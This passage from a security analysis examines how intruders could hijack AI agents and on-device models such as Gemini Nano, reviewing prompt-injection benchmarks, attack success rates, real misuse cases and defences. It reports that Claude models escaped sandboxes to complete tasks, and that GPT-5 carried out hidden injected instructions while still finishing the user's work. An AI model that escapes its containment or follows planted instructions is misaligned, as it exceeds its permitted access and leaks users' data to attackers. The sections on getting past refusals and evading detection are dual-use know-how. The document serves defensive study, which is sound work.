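The model wrote the code, but the researchers had already decided what each part of the program should do. A competent programmer could have written the same functions beforehand. Having the model write them later helps the attacker avoid detection, because a scanner can't find code that hasn't been written yet. Oesch and colleagues call the demonstration preliminary and give no success rates, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

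### Safety training as a security feature

An intruder who relies on the victim's model has to deal with its refusals. The Gemma model wrote a function for listing files, which is ordinary administrative work, but refused an openly malicious request. The researchers eventually got it to comply. They point out that what works on one model may fail on another, so an attacker would have to prepare for many models or accept more failures. The attacker could also include finished code in the malware as a fallback, but a scanner could then detect that code.

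Oesch and colleagues therefore advise organisations to treat safety training as a security feature as well as an ethical safeguard. A computer with no local model isn't exposed to this attack. On a computer that has one, a model that refuses firmly gives more protection than one that gives way easily. The most exposed computers are those with an "uncensored" model, altered to remove its safety restrictions. People install these models for legitimate purposes such as fiction and research, but the paper compares them to administration tools that give an intruder more to work with.

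The argument is plausible, and refusals did keep some files from the Nx attacker. But Oesch and colleagues did not measure how much protection safety training gives. The training also works only when the model recognises a request as harmful, and intruders often want things that an honest user might also ask for. Fleshman and Lucas had Gemini Nano look for passwords and keys, and they don't mention any refusals.

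Google's browser developers don't rely on refusals either. The *Chrome Security FAQ* from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, says that the guardrails on Chrome's AI features "do not form a security boundary". Organisations can accept this and still follow Oesch and colleagues' advice if they expect safety training to stop some attacks, as antivirus software does, but not all of them.

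### What Gemini Nano could do

In November 2026, William Fleshman of the Army Cyber Institute and Joseph Lucas of NVIDIA published their tests of Gemini Nano, a model that ordinary users may not realise they have. They wanted to know whether it is good enough to help an intruder. They assumed the intruder had an ordinary user's rights and used only the model and software that come with the computer or browser. They ran all the tests on one laptop.

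In 840 tests of its ability to use tools, Gemini Nano responded correctly 86% of the time. It scored 90% when it had one suitable tool and 92% when it had to choose among several. When no tool suited the request, it should have done nothing, but in a quarter of those cases it made up a plausible-looking call. Each test was a single request, so the results don't show how well the model handles a longer job.

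Fleshman and Lucas also gave the model 500 files and asked which ones contained credentials. Half contained real credentials, and half contained decoys such as placeholder passwords. The model found about 232 of the 250 files with real credentials (a recall of 0.93) but also flagged about 125 of the 250 decoys, so only 65% of the files it flagged contained real credentials (a precision of 0.65).

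Precision rose to 0.90 when the researchers replaced the decoys with ordinary program files. They consider this closer to a real computer, where decoys are rare. But files with credentials are rare too. If half the files in this test contained credentials, as before, the model wrongly flagged about one ordinary file in ten. On a computer with 20 credential files among 10,000, it would find about 19 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. At the laptop's fastest speed of 1.4 seconds per prompt, checking all 10,000 files would take nearly four hours, even with one prompt per file.

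An intruder might accept that, since 1,000 files are easier to search than 10,000. The study didn't compare the model with an ordinary search program, so it doesn't show whether the model would help him more. The Nx attack doesn't show this either.

The model's other results need similar caution. Its combined score for precision and recall was 0.92 when detecting whether an email contained any personal data, but 0.74 for more sensitive data such as financial details. Another AI model supplied the answers counted as correct, so the scores partly measure how often the two models agreed. Gemini Nano classified 98% of 250 pictures correctly, but the pictures came from a collection whose ten categories were chosen because they are easy to tell apart.

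### Who supplied the plan

Fleshman and Lucas then combined these abilities in a simulated operation. The model had to read a password in a picture of a desk, use it to open an encrypted archive, find which of five files contained a private key, and copy that file to another folder. The picture was artificial, and the researchers supplied the tools for each action.

When the model had only a general goal of recovering credentials, it succeeded in 60% of trials. It carried out individual steps well but planned badly. Sometimes it found the key but did not go on to copy the file, and it used up its 20-step limit on needless actions.

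The researchers then gave the model a numbered plan, and their program kept a checklist of what it had done. The model succeeded in 41 of 50 trials, or 82%. In two of the nine failures, it identified the key but copied a to-do list instead of the right file. In the other seven, it misread the password and kept trying. By the time it read the password correctly, it had too few steps left to finish.

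Getting 41 successes out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate between about 69% and 90%. The paper doesn't clearly state how many trials the 60% comes from, so some of the difference could be due to chance. The study also introduced the plan and the checklist together and doesn't separate their effects.

Fleshman and Lucas conclude that the model is unreliable at planning but reliable at executing someone else's plan. "Reliable" is an overstatement, because the model fails almost one time in five, while PowerShell runs the same command correctly every time. But PowerShell has no built-in ability to read a password in a photograph or judge which of five documents matters. The model did both, following a strategy supplied by a person.

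In the plan, that person also told the model where to find the password and what the archive contained. An intruder new to the machine wouldn't know this, and finding out such things was much of the work for Volt Typhoon's operators. The 60% result therefore better indicates what the model could do without such help, although even then it was working in a small, prepared environment with a key to find.

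### Losing the provider's help

When malware uses a remote model, the model's provider can act against it. PROMPTFLUX, for example, relied on Gemini, and Decipher's *Google* (2025) reports that Google disabled the assets linked to the attacker's activity.

Some attackers have responded by using several models. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) describes CLOSEDQUORUM, which queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini before choosing its next action and doesn't depend on any single one. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes malware that uses a model to rank victims' assets by value and can switch models if one refuses, or run without AI. A provider can cut off such malware's access to its own service but can't stop the malware alone.

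No provider can do this with an on-device model, because the intruder has no account for Google to close and Google doesn't see his requests. Fleshman and Lucas's trials produced no network traffic, so a defender would have to look for signs on the computer itself, such as process records that show a script starting Chrome. Microsoft's antivirus software flagged one version of the researchers' program, but not the smaller version they used for the operation.

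Google keeps some influence over the model through updates. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, the company regularly releases new versions, and Chrome checks for them when it starts. An update could make the model refuse more requests, but it would affect every user, not only the intruder. Google also can't hide the model from him. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* says it isn't feasible to stop people from seeing a model's output, or the learned numbers that make it up, when the model runs on their own device.

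### Chrome's threat model

Chrome's threat model, the set of attackers it is meant to stop, does not include someone who has logged in as the user or can run software with the user's rights. The Chromium project explains that such a person can read the user's files, change settings and replace programs, including Chrome. No application could offer a serious guarantee against such an attacker. Microsoft's Edge team takes a similar view in *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't*, which lists local attacks among the reports that don't qualify for a reward.

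Chromium says it may treat prompt injection from a web page as a security issue if the injection leaks information or causes unintended actions. The page's author is an outsider with no rights on the computer, so Chrome has a security boundary to enforce.

On 10 November 2026, Fleshman reported to Google that an intruder could bypass the user action Chrome requires before it downloads the model. Google marked the report "Won't Fix", which is consistent with its threat model.

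Fleshman and Lucas reply that this policy makes Chrome more attractive to intruders, because Google may leave their methods in place and organisations then have to deal with the consequences. They suggest that browser makers report to administrators which sites use the model and how often, and tie each downloaded copy to the browser profile that downloaded it. They would also like browsers to show users when the model is running, as they already do for the camera and microphone. They don't ask Google to change its threat model. TrendAI, a security vendor, makes a related complaint in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* that any secure website can run Chrome's model without a consent prompt or a usage indicator.

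Google is right that keeping the intruder away from the model wouldn't protect the clerk's files, since he could already read them. But Google's argument is about what Chrome can guarantee, and a record of model use can help defenders without being a guarantee. The script logging that Microsoft added to PowerShell is useful in the same way.

### Switching the models off

Until browser makers add such records, an organisation's most direct defence is to disable the model. Fleshman and Lucas identify two Chrome policies that fully prevent its use. Administrators can apply these settings to all their computers. Edge has a similar policy, which Microsoft describes in *Allow pages to use the built-in AI APIs*.

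| Policy | Effect when an administrator uses it to disable AI | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled | Chrome reports the model as unavailable | Web applications that use built-in AI stop working |
| Chrome's GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings | Chrome deletes the model and doesn't download it again | Chrome's on-device AI features stop working |
| Edge's BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled | Requests from websites to the built-in AI return errors | Web applications that use built-in AI stop working |

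Chrome and Edge allow built-in AI unless an administrator disables it. Two other Chrome policies restrict developer tools, but the researchers advise against relying on them because they don't block the model in general.

Removing Gemini Nano may make a break-in slightly easier. A Google spokesperson told Android Authority that the model powers scam detection in Chrome, and many intruders get their foothold by deceiving someone. Removal would also give an intruder less help after the break-in, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Fleshman and Lucas recommend disabling the model where people have no use for it and otherwise treating it like PowerShell, as a useful tool that needs monitoring.

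The US defence configuration guide for Chrome went further by requiring the browser's local generative AI model to be disabled. STIG Viewer's *GenAI local foundational model must be disabled* (2025) reproduces the rule, which dates from May 2025, well before Fleshman and Lucas's tests. The guide rates failure to disable the model as a medium-severity problem.

Home users have had less control. Android Authority (2026) reported in May that Chrome had a simple setting for removing the model, but that not everyone could use it. According to a researcher quoted by Windows Central, Chrome downloads the file again if a user deletes it.

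Except on ChromeOS, Google might not fix ways around these policies, because Chromium does not by default treat company policies as a security boundary. The policies also have no effect on models that employees install separately, like the one in Oesch and colleagues' demonstration. An attacker could also bring their own model, which would no longer be living off the land, but *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) found that even very small models still need too much computing power for widespread use in malware.

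### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

By early December 2026, no public report had described a real intruder using a model that ran on the victim's computer. QUIETVAULT came closest, but the agents it hijacked used remote models.

Other examples that look like real attacks are also research. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, the security company ESET first mistook PromptLock, an AI-powered ransomware prototype from New York University, for an active threat. The security company Dreadnode has also built a prototype that uses an on-device model, according to the newsletter Import AI.

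The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that attackers aren't abusing local models than it would be for remote models. Google can find abuse of Gemini in its own records, but nobody has similar records for Gemini Nano. Still, attackers have good reasons not to use local models yet, since remote models are more capable and ordinary code can do much of the same searching.

Criminals have also used downloadable models as bait. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned nearly 3.3 million public model collections on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two contained a Windows program that gives an attacker remote control, and three were designed to make AI agents download and run a script. A download doesn't show that the malware ran or that an agent ran the script, so the "victims"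 in the title may not all have been affected.

This is closer to the poisoned Nx packages than to living off the land, because the attacker supplied the model and the victim brought it in. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, but people who had already downloaded a file still had it. One of the malicious files was still available that day from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads.

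## Does a more capable model give the hijacker more power?

Gemini Nano was better at carrying out a plan than at making one. A stronger model might do both well, so an attacker who hijacked it would need less skill. But AI companies also train newer models to resist hijacking, so the attacker may never get to use the model's extra ability. Whether attackers gain overall depends on whether the added ability outweighs the added resistance.

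### Four factors

An attacker's expected gain from a victim's agent is the product of four factors:

expected gain = chance that a working agent is present × chance that it complies × chance that it then succeeds × value of what it can reach

The model complies if it tries to do what the attacker wants. It may instead refuse, ignore the instruction or never read it. The formula only organizes four numbers, and not all of them are available even for the well-documented Nx attack. GitGuardian reports how often the victims' agents produced the list the attacker wanted, but that figure combines compliance with success.

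For PowerShell, the first two factors are close to 1 on most Windows computers. Success depends on the intruder's own skill, and value depends on the account he is using.

A new model can change an AI agent's compliance and success in opposite directions. The numbers in this table are invented. They are for a company whose payroll records are worth $10,000 to an attacker and that has a working agent on half of its computers.

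| Invented case | Present | Complies | Succeeds | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in an email, older model | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 | $1,000 |
| Instructions hidden in an email, newer model | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 | $225 |
| Ordinary-looking request from the clerk's account, older model | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.5 | $2,250 |
| Ordinary-looking request from the clerk's account, newer model | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.9 | $3,600 |

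When the attacker hides instructions in an email, the newer model is almost twice as good at the job but less than a quarter as useful to him, because it so rarely follows them. An intruder in the clerk's account can make a request the clerk might make. The newer model has little reason to refuse it, so the intruder benefits from most of the model's extra skill.

Compliance also has more room to change than skill does. A model that succeeds half the time can at most double its success rate, but its compliance could fall to a tenth or a hundredth of what it was. Greater skill matters most when the older model could hardly do the job.

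A better model may also let an attacker reach more valuable data, if the company trusts it with more access. In the email example, hijacking the newer model would again be worth $1,000 to the attacker if the model's permissions covered records worth about $44,000.

### AgentDojo and the first results

The attack success rate counts only attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, so a model can have a low rate either because it resists the attack or because it is not capable enough to carry it out.

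This affected one of the best-known early tests, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). *AgentDojo* simulated an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency. It gave ten models 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and hid instructions in the material the agents read. Combining the tasks with attackers' goals produced 629 test cases.

The more useful models were generally easier to hijack. Command R+, the weakest, completed 25% of its tasks when nobody was attacking, and the attack succeeded in 1% of tests. GPT-4o completed 69%, and the attack succeeded in 48%. Across the ten models, the correlation between the two figures is about 0.7.

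Debenedetti and colleagues called this a form of inverse scaling, meaning that results get worse as models improve. Their explanation was that weak models often try to follow the hidden instruction but fail to carry it out. Even GPT-4o never achieved one goal that had two unrelated parts, booking the most expensive hotel in Paris and emailing the user's personal information to the attacker, though it often managed one of them.

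Claude 3 Opus did not fit the pattern. It completed 67% of its tasks, about as many as GPT-4o, but the attack succeeded in only 11% of tests, a quarter of the rate against GPT-4o. This suggests that something other than ability determined how well the models resisted. Both models are now several generations old, but later tests with newer ones suggest the same.

### Public competitions

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a competition to attack AI agents, sponsored by Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The agents did 44 simulated jobs, such as handling medical records, and each had rules to follow. Participants made them break those rules more than 62,000 times.

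Some participants wrote to the agent directly, as an intruder using a clerk's account could. Others hid instructions in material the agent read, as an outsider would. The hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions on average, compared with 5.7% for the direct requests.

Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios after one attempt, and most did so in nearly all of them after ten.

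The researchers compared these results with scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The more capable models were somewhat harder to attack overall, but many did not fit the trend. The OpenAI models o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but differed greatly in their resistance to attack. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored higher on ability tests, but its resistance did not improve to match.

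The attacks in Gray Swan's later competition were closer to those an outsider would make. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested only hidden instructions, and in nearly all scenarios an attack succeeded only if the agent also kept it out of its final answer to the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

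More capable models again resisted attacks slightly better, but the correlation was weak (−0.31), and with so few models it could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models resisted better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku, 1.0% against Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus.

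Some of the paper's authors work for companies whose models were in the competition, although the participants did not know which model they were attacking. The participants had an easier job than a real outside attacker, because they could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause.

### An independent test from October 2026

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models long command-line tasks, such as fixing a program or setting up a server. They hid instructions in files, program output and other material the agents would come across. In 26,220 attacks on undefended agents, the average success rate across the models was 19.6%.

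Newer and more capable models were not consistently safer. GPT-5 had a rate of 26.3%, compared with 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for GPT-5 Nano, a smaller, weaker model. GPT-5 often treated the hidden instruction as a necessary part of the job and carried it out along with the user's request. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would usually have seen nothing wrong.

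No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. Most attacks therefore failed for other reasons, such as the agent ignoring the instruction or being unable to carry it out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn against crediting the model, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

The software around the model also mattered. The researchers took 456 attacks that had worked in their own simple set-up and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex, where only 102 worked again. Chance may explain part of this drop, since Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when repeated on the same model. Even so, a hijacking rate describes a model doing a particular job in a particular product, and the rate may be quite different for another job or product.

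### Newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models

AI companies publish some hijacking rates in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. Anthropic's rates have fallen a long way. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's test of agents that operate a web browser, attackers hijacked Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.7% of attempts, Opus 4.8 in 31.5% and Mythos Preview in 5.9% when the models had no added safeguards. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%.

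Anthropic's coding tests show a similar change. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read the system card for Claude Fable 5, reports an attack success rate of 0.41% for Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is also the more capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 but no more capable overall than Fable 5. A successful attack on Fable 5 would have to be worth about five times as much as one on Opus 4.8 for a hijacker to gain as much from the same number of attempts.

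The improvement has not been steady. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model as Fable 5, had the best result so far on an outside test by Gray Swan. But on Anthropic's own coding and computer-use tests, it scored between Opus 4.8 and the earlier Mythos Preview.

OpenAI's rates are also low. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives figures from August 2026 for three versions of GPT-5.6. Attacks through material that the agent read succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. An automated attacker writing directly to Sol succeeded only about 0.05% of the time. Hidden instructions also worked better than direct requests in Zou and colleagues' competition.

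For Gemini, the best evidence comes from outside Google. Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model. About 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. But in the October test by Nguyen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest rate, at 41.9%. Neither study covers Google's latest models.

Ranking the companies by these numbers would be a mistake, because the companies tested different kinds of agent against different attacks. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only one route into the agent and only attacks OpenAI already knew. Comparisons within one company's test are more reliable, and they show that a company can make a model both more capable and harder to hijack. They don't show that the extra capability causes the resistance. If it did, models of similar ability should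 resist about equally well, but their resistance differs from company to company.

### One attempt or many

Hijacking rates for Claude Opus 4.5 differ widely between tests. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the rate was 0.5%, but many of the attempts were poor. When they tried only attacks that had already worked on some model, the rate was 2.5%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, with very strong attacks, where the rate was 4.7% for one attempt and 63% for a hundred.

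If each attempt independently succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 4.7%, this gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual figures were lower, which suggests that some situations are easy to exploit while others resist repeated attacks.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
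| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10; 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 controlling a computer screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, the benchmark from Zou and colleagues' competition | 0.1% | Near zero within 100 |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which also reports that safeguards reduced the 78.6% only to 57.1%. The same model resisted every attack in one setting but was usually compromised in the other, so companies need to know how it performs in the kind of agent they use.

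Mythos Preview's result comes from a third-party summary, *Prompt Injection Robustness*. The result is a large improvement on those from 2025, when ten attempts were enough to succeed against most models. But the benchmark's attacks date from the 2025 competition, and people attacking Mythos Preview itself might find better ones. Dziemian and colleagues warn that fixed tests like this one quickly go out of date.

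The rate that matters depends on the attacker. An intruder in the clerk's account can reword a request until the agent complies, although each failure may leave a record. QUIETVAULT's author had to choose the wording before the malware reached a victim, and the malware could not improve it there.

A stranger attacking by email can make up for a low success rate by sending the same message to many people. At a rate of 0.5%, a message that 10,000 assistants read would hijack about 50 of them. Real rates could be lower because the stranger knows less than the participants in these tests did.

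### How much skill the attacker would get

Once a model complies, its skill matters, and the newest models are highly skilled. OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber skill. To reach this level, a model must be able either to find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

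A hijacker might not be able to use all of this skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two forms of one model. Fable 5.1, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain cybersecurity tasks. Someone who hijacks a company's Fable agent therefore gets less help with hacking than the model could give. But the safeguards may do little to protect the payroll records, since finding and summarising a document is ordinary office work.

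Reports of real attacks in 2026 show what models can do for unskilled people. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes how OALABS researchers recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server where the attacker had installed Claude Code and Codex. He easily got past most of the tools' restrictions. His instructions were often vague, and Claude worked out the rest, including which services were exposed, what flaws they might have and how to exploit them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, notes that the attacker remained a beginner and left serious gaps in his own work.

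Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives more examples, from December 2025 to August 2026. It describes people Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one intrusion, the attackers started with a single stolen developer token and gained full control of the victim's cloud in about three hours. In another, criminals took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

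Skilled attackers benefit too. One group used agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. When a product had, the agents rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. The group's human operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. Anthropic considers the group's methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage.

### Why these attacks are only indirect evidence

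In these cases the attackers generally ran the agents themselves, through their own model accounts or stolen keys. They could choose a model, connect it to hacking tools and try again after a refusal. A hijacker has to accept the victim's model, tools and restrictions.

How an attacker organises the work also matters. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, or how attackers direct and combine the AI's work, now separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer does. Someone who sends one hidden instruction to a stranger's assistant can do very little orchestration.

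The published cases are also a poor guide to how often attackers succeed, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and says they aren't typical. The reports don't show how the same people would have done without AI, either. After the Nx attack, intruders took over a company's cloud mainly through a stolen token and excessive permissions.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models during this period. The cyber attacks it describes all used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. This would fit the idea that a more capable model can be less useful to attackers if it complies less often, and Anthropic says its safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. But Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, so attackers had less than three months to start using it. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed.

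Attackers who have a capable agent of their own also need less skill from the victim's agent. An intruder could plan the attack with his own agent and use the victim's only to reach the files. The spread of capable models would then make hacking easier without making hijacked agents much more valuable. The victim's model would still be useful to an intruder who wants to avoid outside traffic, and in malware that has to work without contacting its author.

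### Disagreement about future attacks

Zeki Turedi of CrowdStrike expects agents to make living off the land "much more dangerous" because of their reach, and his argument depends very little on models becoming more skilled. He told ITPro that attackers follow their victims' spending, as they did when companies moved to cloud services and then to online business software. In terms of the four factors, he predicts that more victims will have an agent and that those agents will have access to more valuable things.

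The hijackings so far mostly support Turedi. EchoLeak and agentjacking depended mainly on the agents' access, and those risks would remain even if models stopped improving. But companies can reduce an agent's access, so wider use doesn't have to increase the danger as fast as he fears.

Fleshman and Lucas are more concerned with the model's skill. They regard Gemini Nano's errors as the main limit on its use by intruders and expect later versions to make fewer. Google wants the model to be better at reading, summarising and acting on web pages, and an intruder can use each improvement for free to search a victim's files.

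The prediction is convincing for on-device models, because an intruder's requests can look like ordinary reading and summarising. These models are therefore likely to keep complying at a high rate as they become more skilled. The argument applies less well to an outsider attacking a remote agent through an email, because the model's maker can improve its resistance along with its skill.

Other researchers put more weight on refusals and errors. Wiz found that the AI part of the Nx attack worked in under a quarter of cases, and Oesch and colleagues argue that safety training can protect the computer a model runs on. Better models should make fewer errors, which helps the attacker, but whether they refuse will depend on how companies train them.

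Training a model to refuse more often makes it less useful for legitimate work. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones, and customers will tolerate only so many of those refusals. Refusals also did little against the hidden instructions in the test by Nguyen and colleagues. They are more likely to help when an attacker openly asks for something harmful, as in some versions of the Nx attack.

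On present evidence, a more capable model most helps an intruder who already has a foothold and can make requests that look normal. For an outsider relying on prompt injection, the best-protected models' stronger resistance may outweigh their extra skill. A direct test would give weaker and stronger models the same permissions in the same product, then measure separately how often each model followed the attacker's instructions and how often it completed the task. The tests described here mostly combine these two measures.

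### The cases compared

Most of the attacks below required little skill from the model, and some did not involve the model at all. The last column is a judgement about whether a more capable model would have made a difference.

| Case | Access gained | Cover | Skill supplied by the tool | Effect of a more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon's use of PowerShell and other Windows tools | The rights of stolen accounts | Strong | None | None |
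| Nx attack | Almost none beyond what the malware had | Uncertain | Some, often wasted on worthless files | Better searches, if it complied |
| UNC6780's changes to project folders | Little at first, but a way to run the malware again | Strong | Little or none | Little or none |
| MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's altered settings | Potentially the computers of other employees | Strong | None | None, because the model made no decision |
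| Instruction file in the Downloads folder | The user's access, if the file came from a website | Some | Enough to follow written instructions | Small, apart from any change in compliance |
| EchoLeak (researchers' demonstration) | Private material that Copilot had retrieved | Strong | Choosing the most sensitive material | Better choices, if it complied |
| Agentjacking (security company's test) | The developer's permissions | Strong | Enough to follow advice and run a package | Small, apart from any change in compliance |
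| Gemini Nano (laboratory test) | None | Some, with no network traffic from the model | Reading files and pictures, and following a plan | Fewer errors and better planning |

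## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, so the damage depends partly on what the agent can do. Many ways to limit that damage come from the defences that organisations developed against the misuse of PowerShell and similar tools. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that the older principles still apply but need adapting.

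### Allowlisting

An allowlist of programs that includes an agent lets it run whether it is summarising an invoice or sending the payroll records to a stranger. Organisations that permitted everything signed by Microsoft had the same problem with PowerShell.

For agents, the approved list has to cover tool calls and destinations. In May 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand released joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It recommends restricting agents to a regularly checked list of approved tools and versions.

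OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) adds that a company that approves a service should not automatically approve everything it can do. For example, searching support tickets is much less risky than changing them. An update may also give a read-only tool the ability to change data, so OpenAI advises blocking the new action until the tool's owner has reviewed it.

These lists are easy to make too broad. Claude Code lets users write rules that allow it to run certain commands without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written such rules. Many of the rules permitted a whole programming language, such as Python, which is nearly the same as permitting every command.

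Allowlisting can therefore be adapted to hijacked agents only if organisations rewrite the lists to specify which actions are allowed. The case for this rests on expert judgement, as neither OpenAI nor the agencies give figures for how many attacks such lists stop.

### Sandboxes and smaller tool sets

A sandbox limits what an agent can do, much as Constrained Language Mode limited what PowerShell scripts could do. In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can read files, but it can write only inside the project folder and has no network access by default. The operating system enforces these limits.

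Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox has to restrict both files and network connections. An agent with free network access could send out the user's keys. An agent with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and then reach the network.

Anthropic uses a stronger barrier for Claude Cowork, its agent for office workers, because office workers are less likely than programmers to recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how the agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The user chooses which folders the agent can reach and can make a folder read-only or prevent deletions. The user's saved passwords stay outside the virtual machine, so an attacker who takes it over can't find them there.

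A good sandbox covers more than Constrained Language Mode did because it also restricts the other programs an agent starts. But it doesn't restrict malware already running outside it, as QUIETVAULT was.

A sandbox also must be active before anything dangerous happens. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers told Anthropic about three flaws in Claude Code that let a malicious project run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic changed the software to wait for the user's answer.

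More capable models are harder to contain with these barriers. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, with no attacker involved. It says capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes nobody thought to block. In its experience, widely used isolation software has been dependable, and the failures have been in parts Anthropic built itself.

An organisation can also give the agent fewer tools. If the clerk's assistant has no tool for sending email, a hijacker can't make it send any. Etay Maor recommends in SecurityWeek making tools read-only by default, with extra checks for any that write files or contact outside websites. An agent that only has to answer questions loses little usefulness under this restriction. Anthropic notes that a company can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that can change live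 data.

### Least privilege and agent identities

Least privilege is harder to apply when an agent does even small tasks with all its user's rights. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, along with credentials that expire when the job is finished.

OpenAI describes how this could work. When the clerk asks an agent to check an invoice, the system creates a token that records who asked, which agent is acting and what the task is. The agent exchanges this for a narrower credential, which might open only the invoice folder and last a few minutes. If a malicious email then hijacks the agent, the credential won't open the payroll records. Such a credential works much like the capabilities Hardy proposed as a remedy for the confused deputy.

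An agent with its own identity can still be a confused deputy if it has more rights than the person using it. In an example from the joint guidance, a company lets an agent install security updates and gives it broad permission to change files. An employee outside the IT department asks it to install an update and delete the firewall's logs. The agent does both, because the system checks only the agent's permissions. A safer system would allow an action only if it was permitted for the agent, the person asking and the task.

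It would also have to repeat that check. The agencies warn about systems that decide what an agent may do only once, when it starts. An attacker who later takes over one of the agent's components can use that old decision to take actions that should have needed a new one.

The Nx attack is good evidence for using short-lived credentials, although ordinary code stole most of the credentials in that attack. Most of the leaked GitHub tokens worked for days. If they had expired within an hour, attackers would have had much less time to open private repositories. Expiry also helps after someone notices a hijacking, because stopping an agent doesn't necessarily cancel the credentials it has already obtained. OpenAI tells companies to prepare both to stop an agent and to cancel its credentials.

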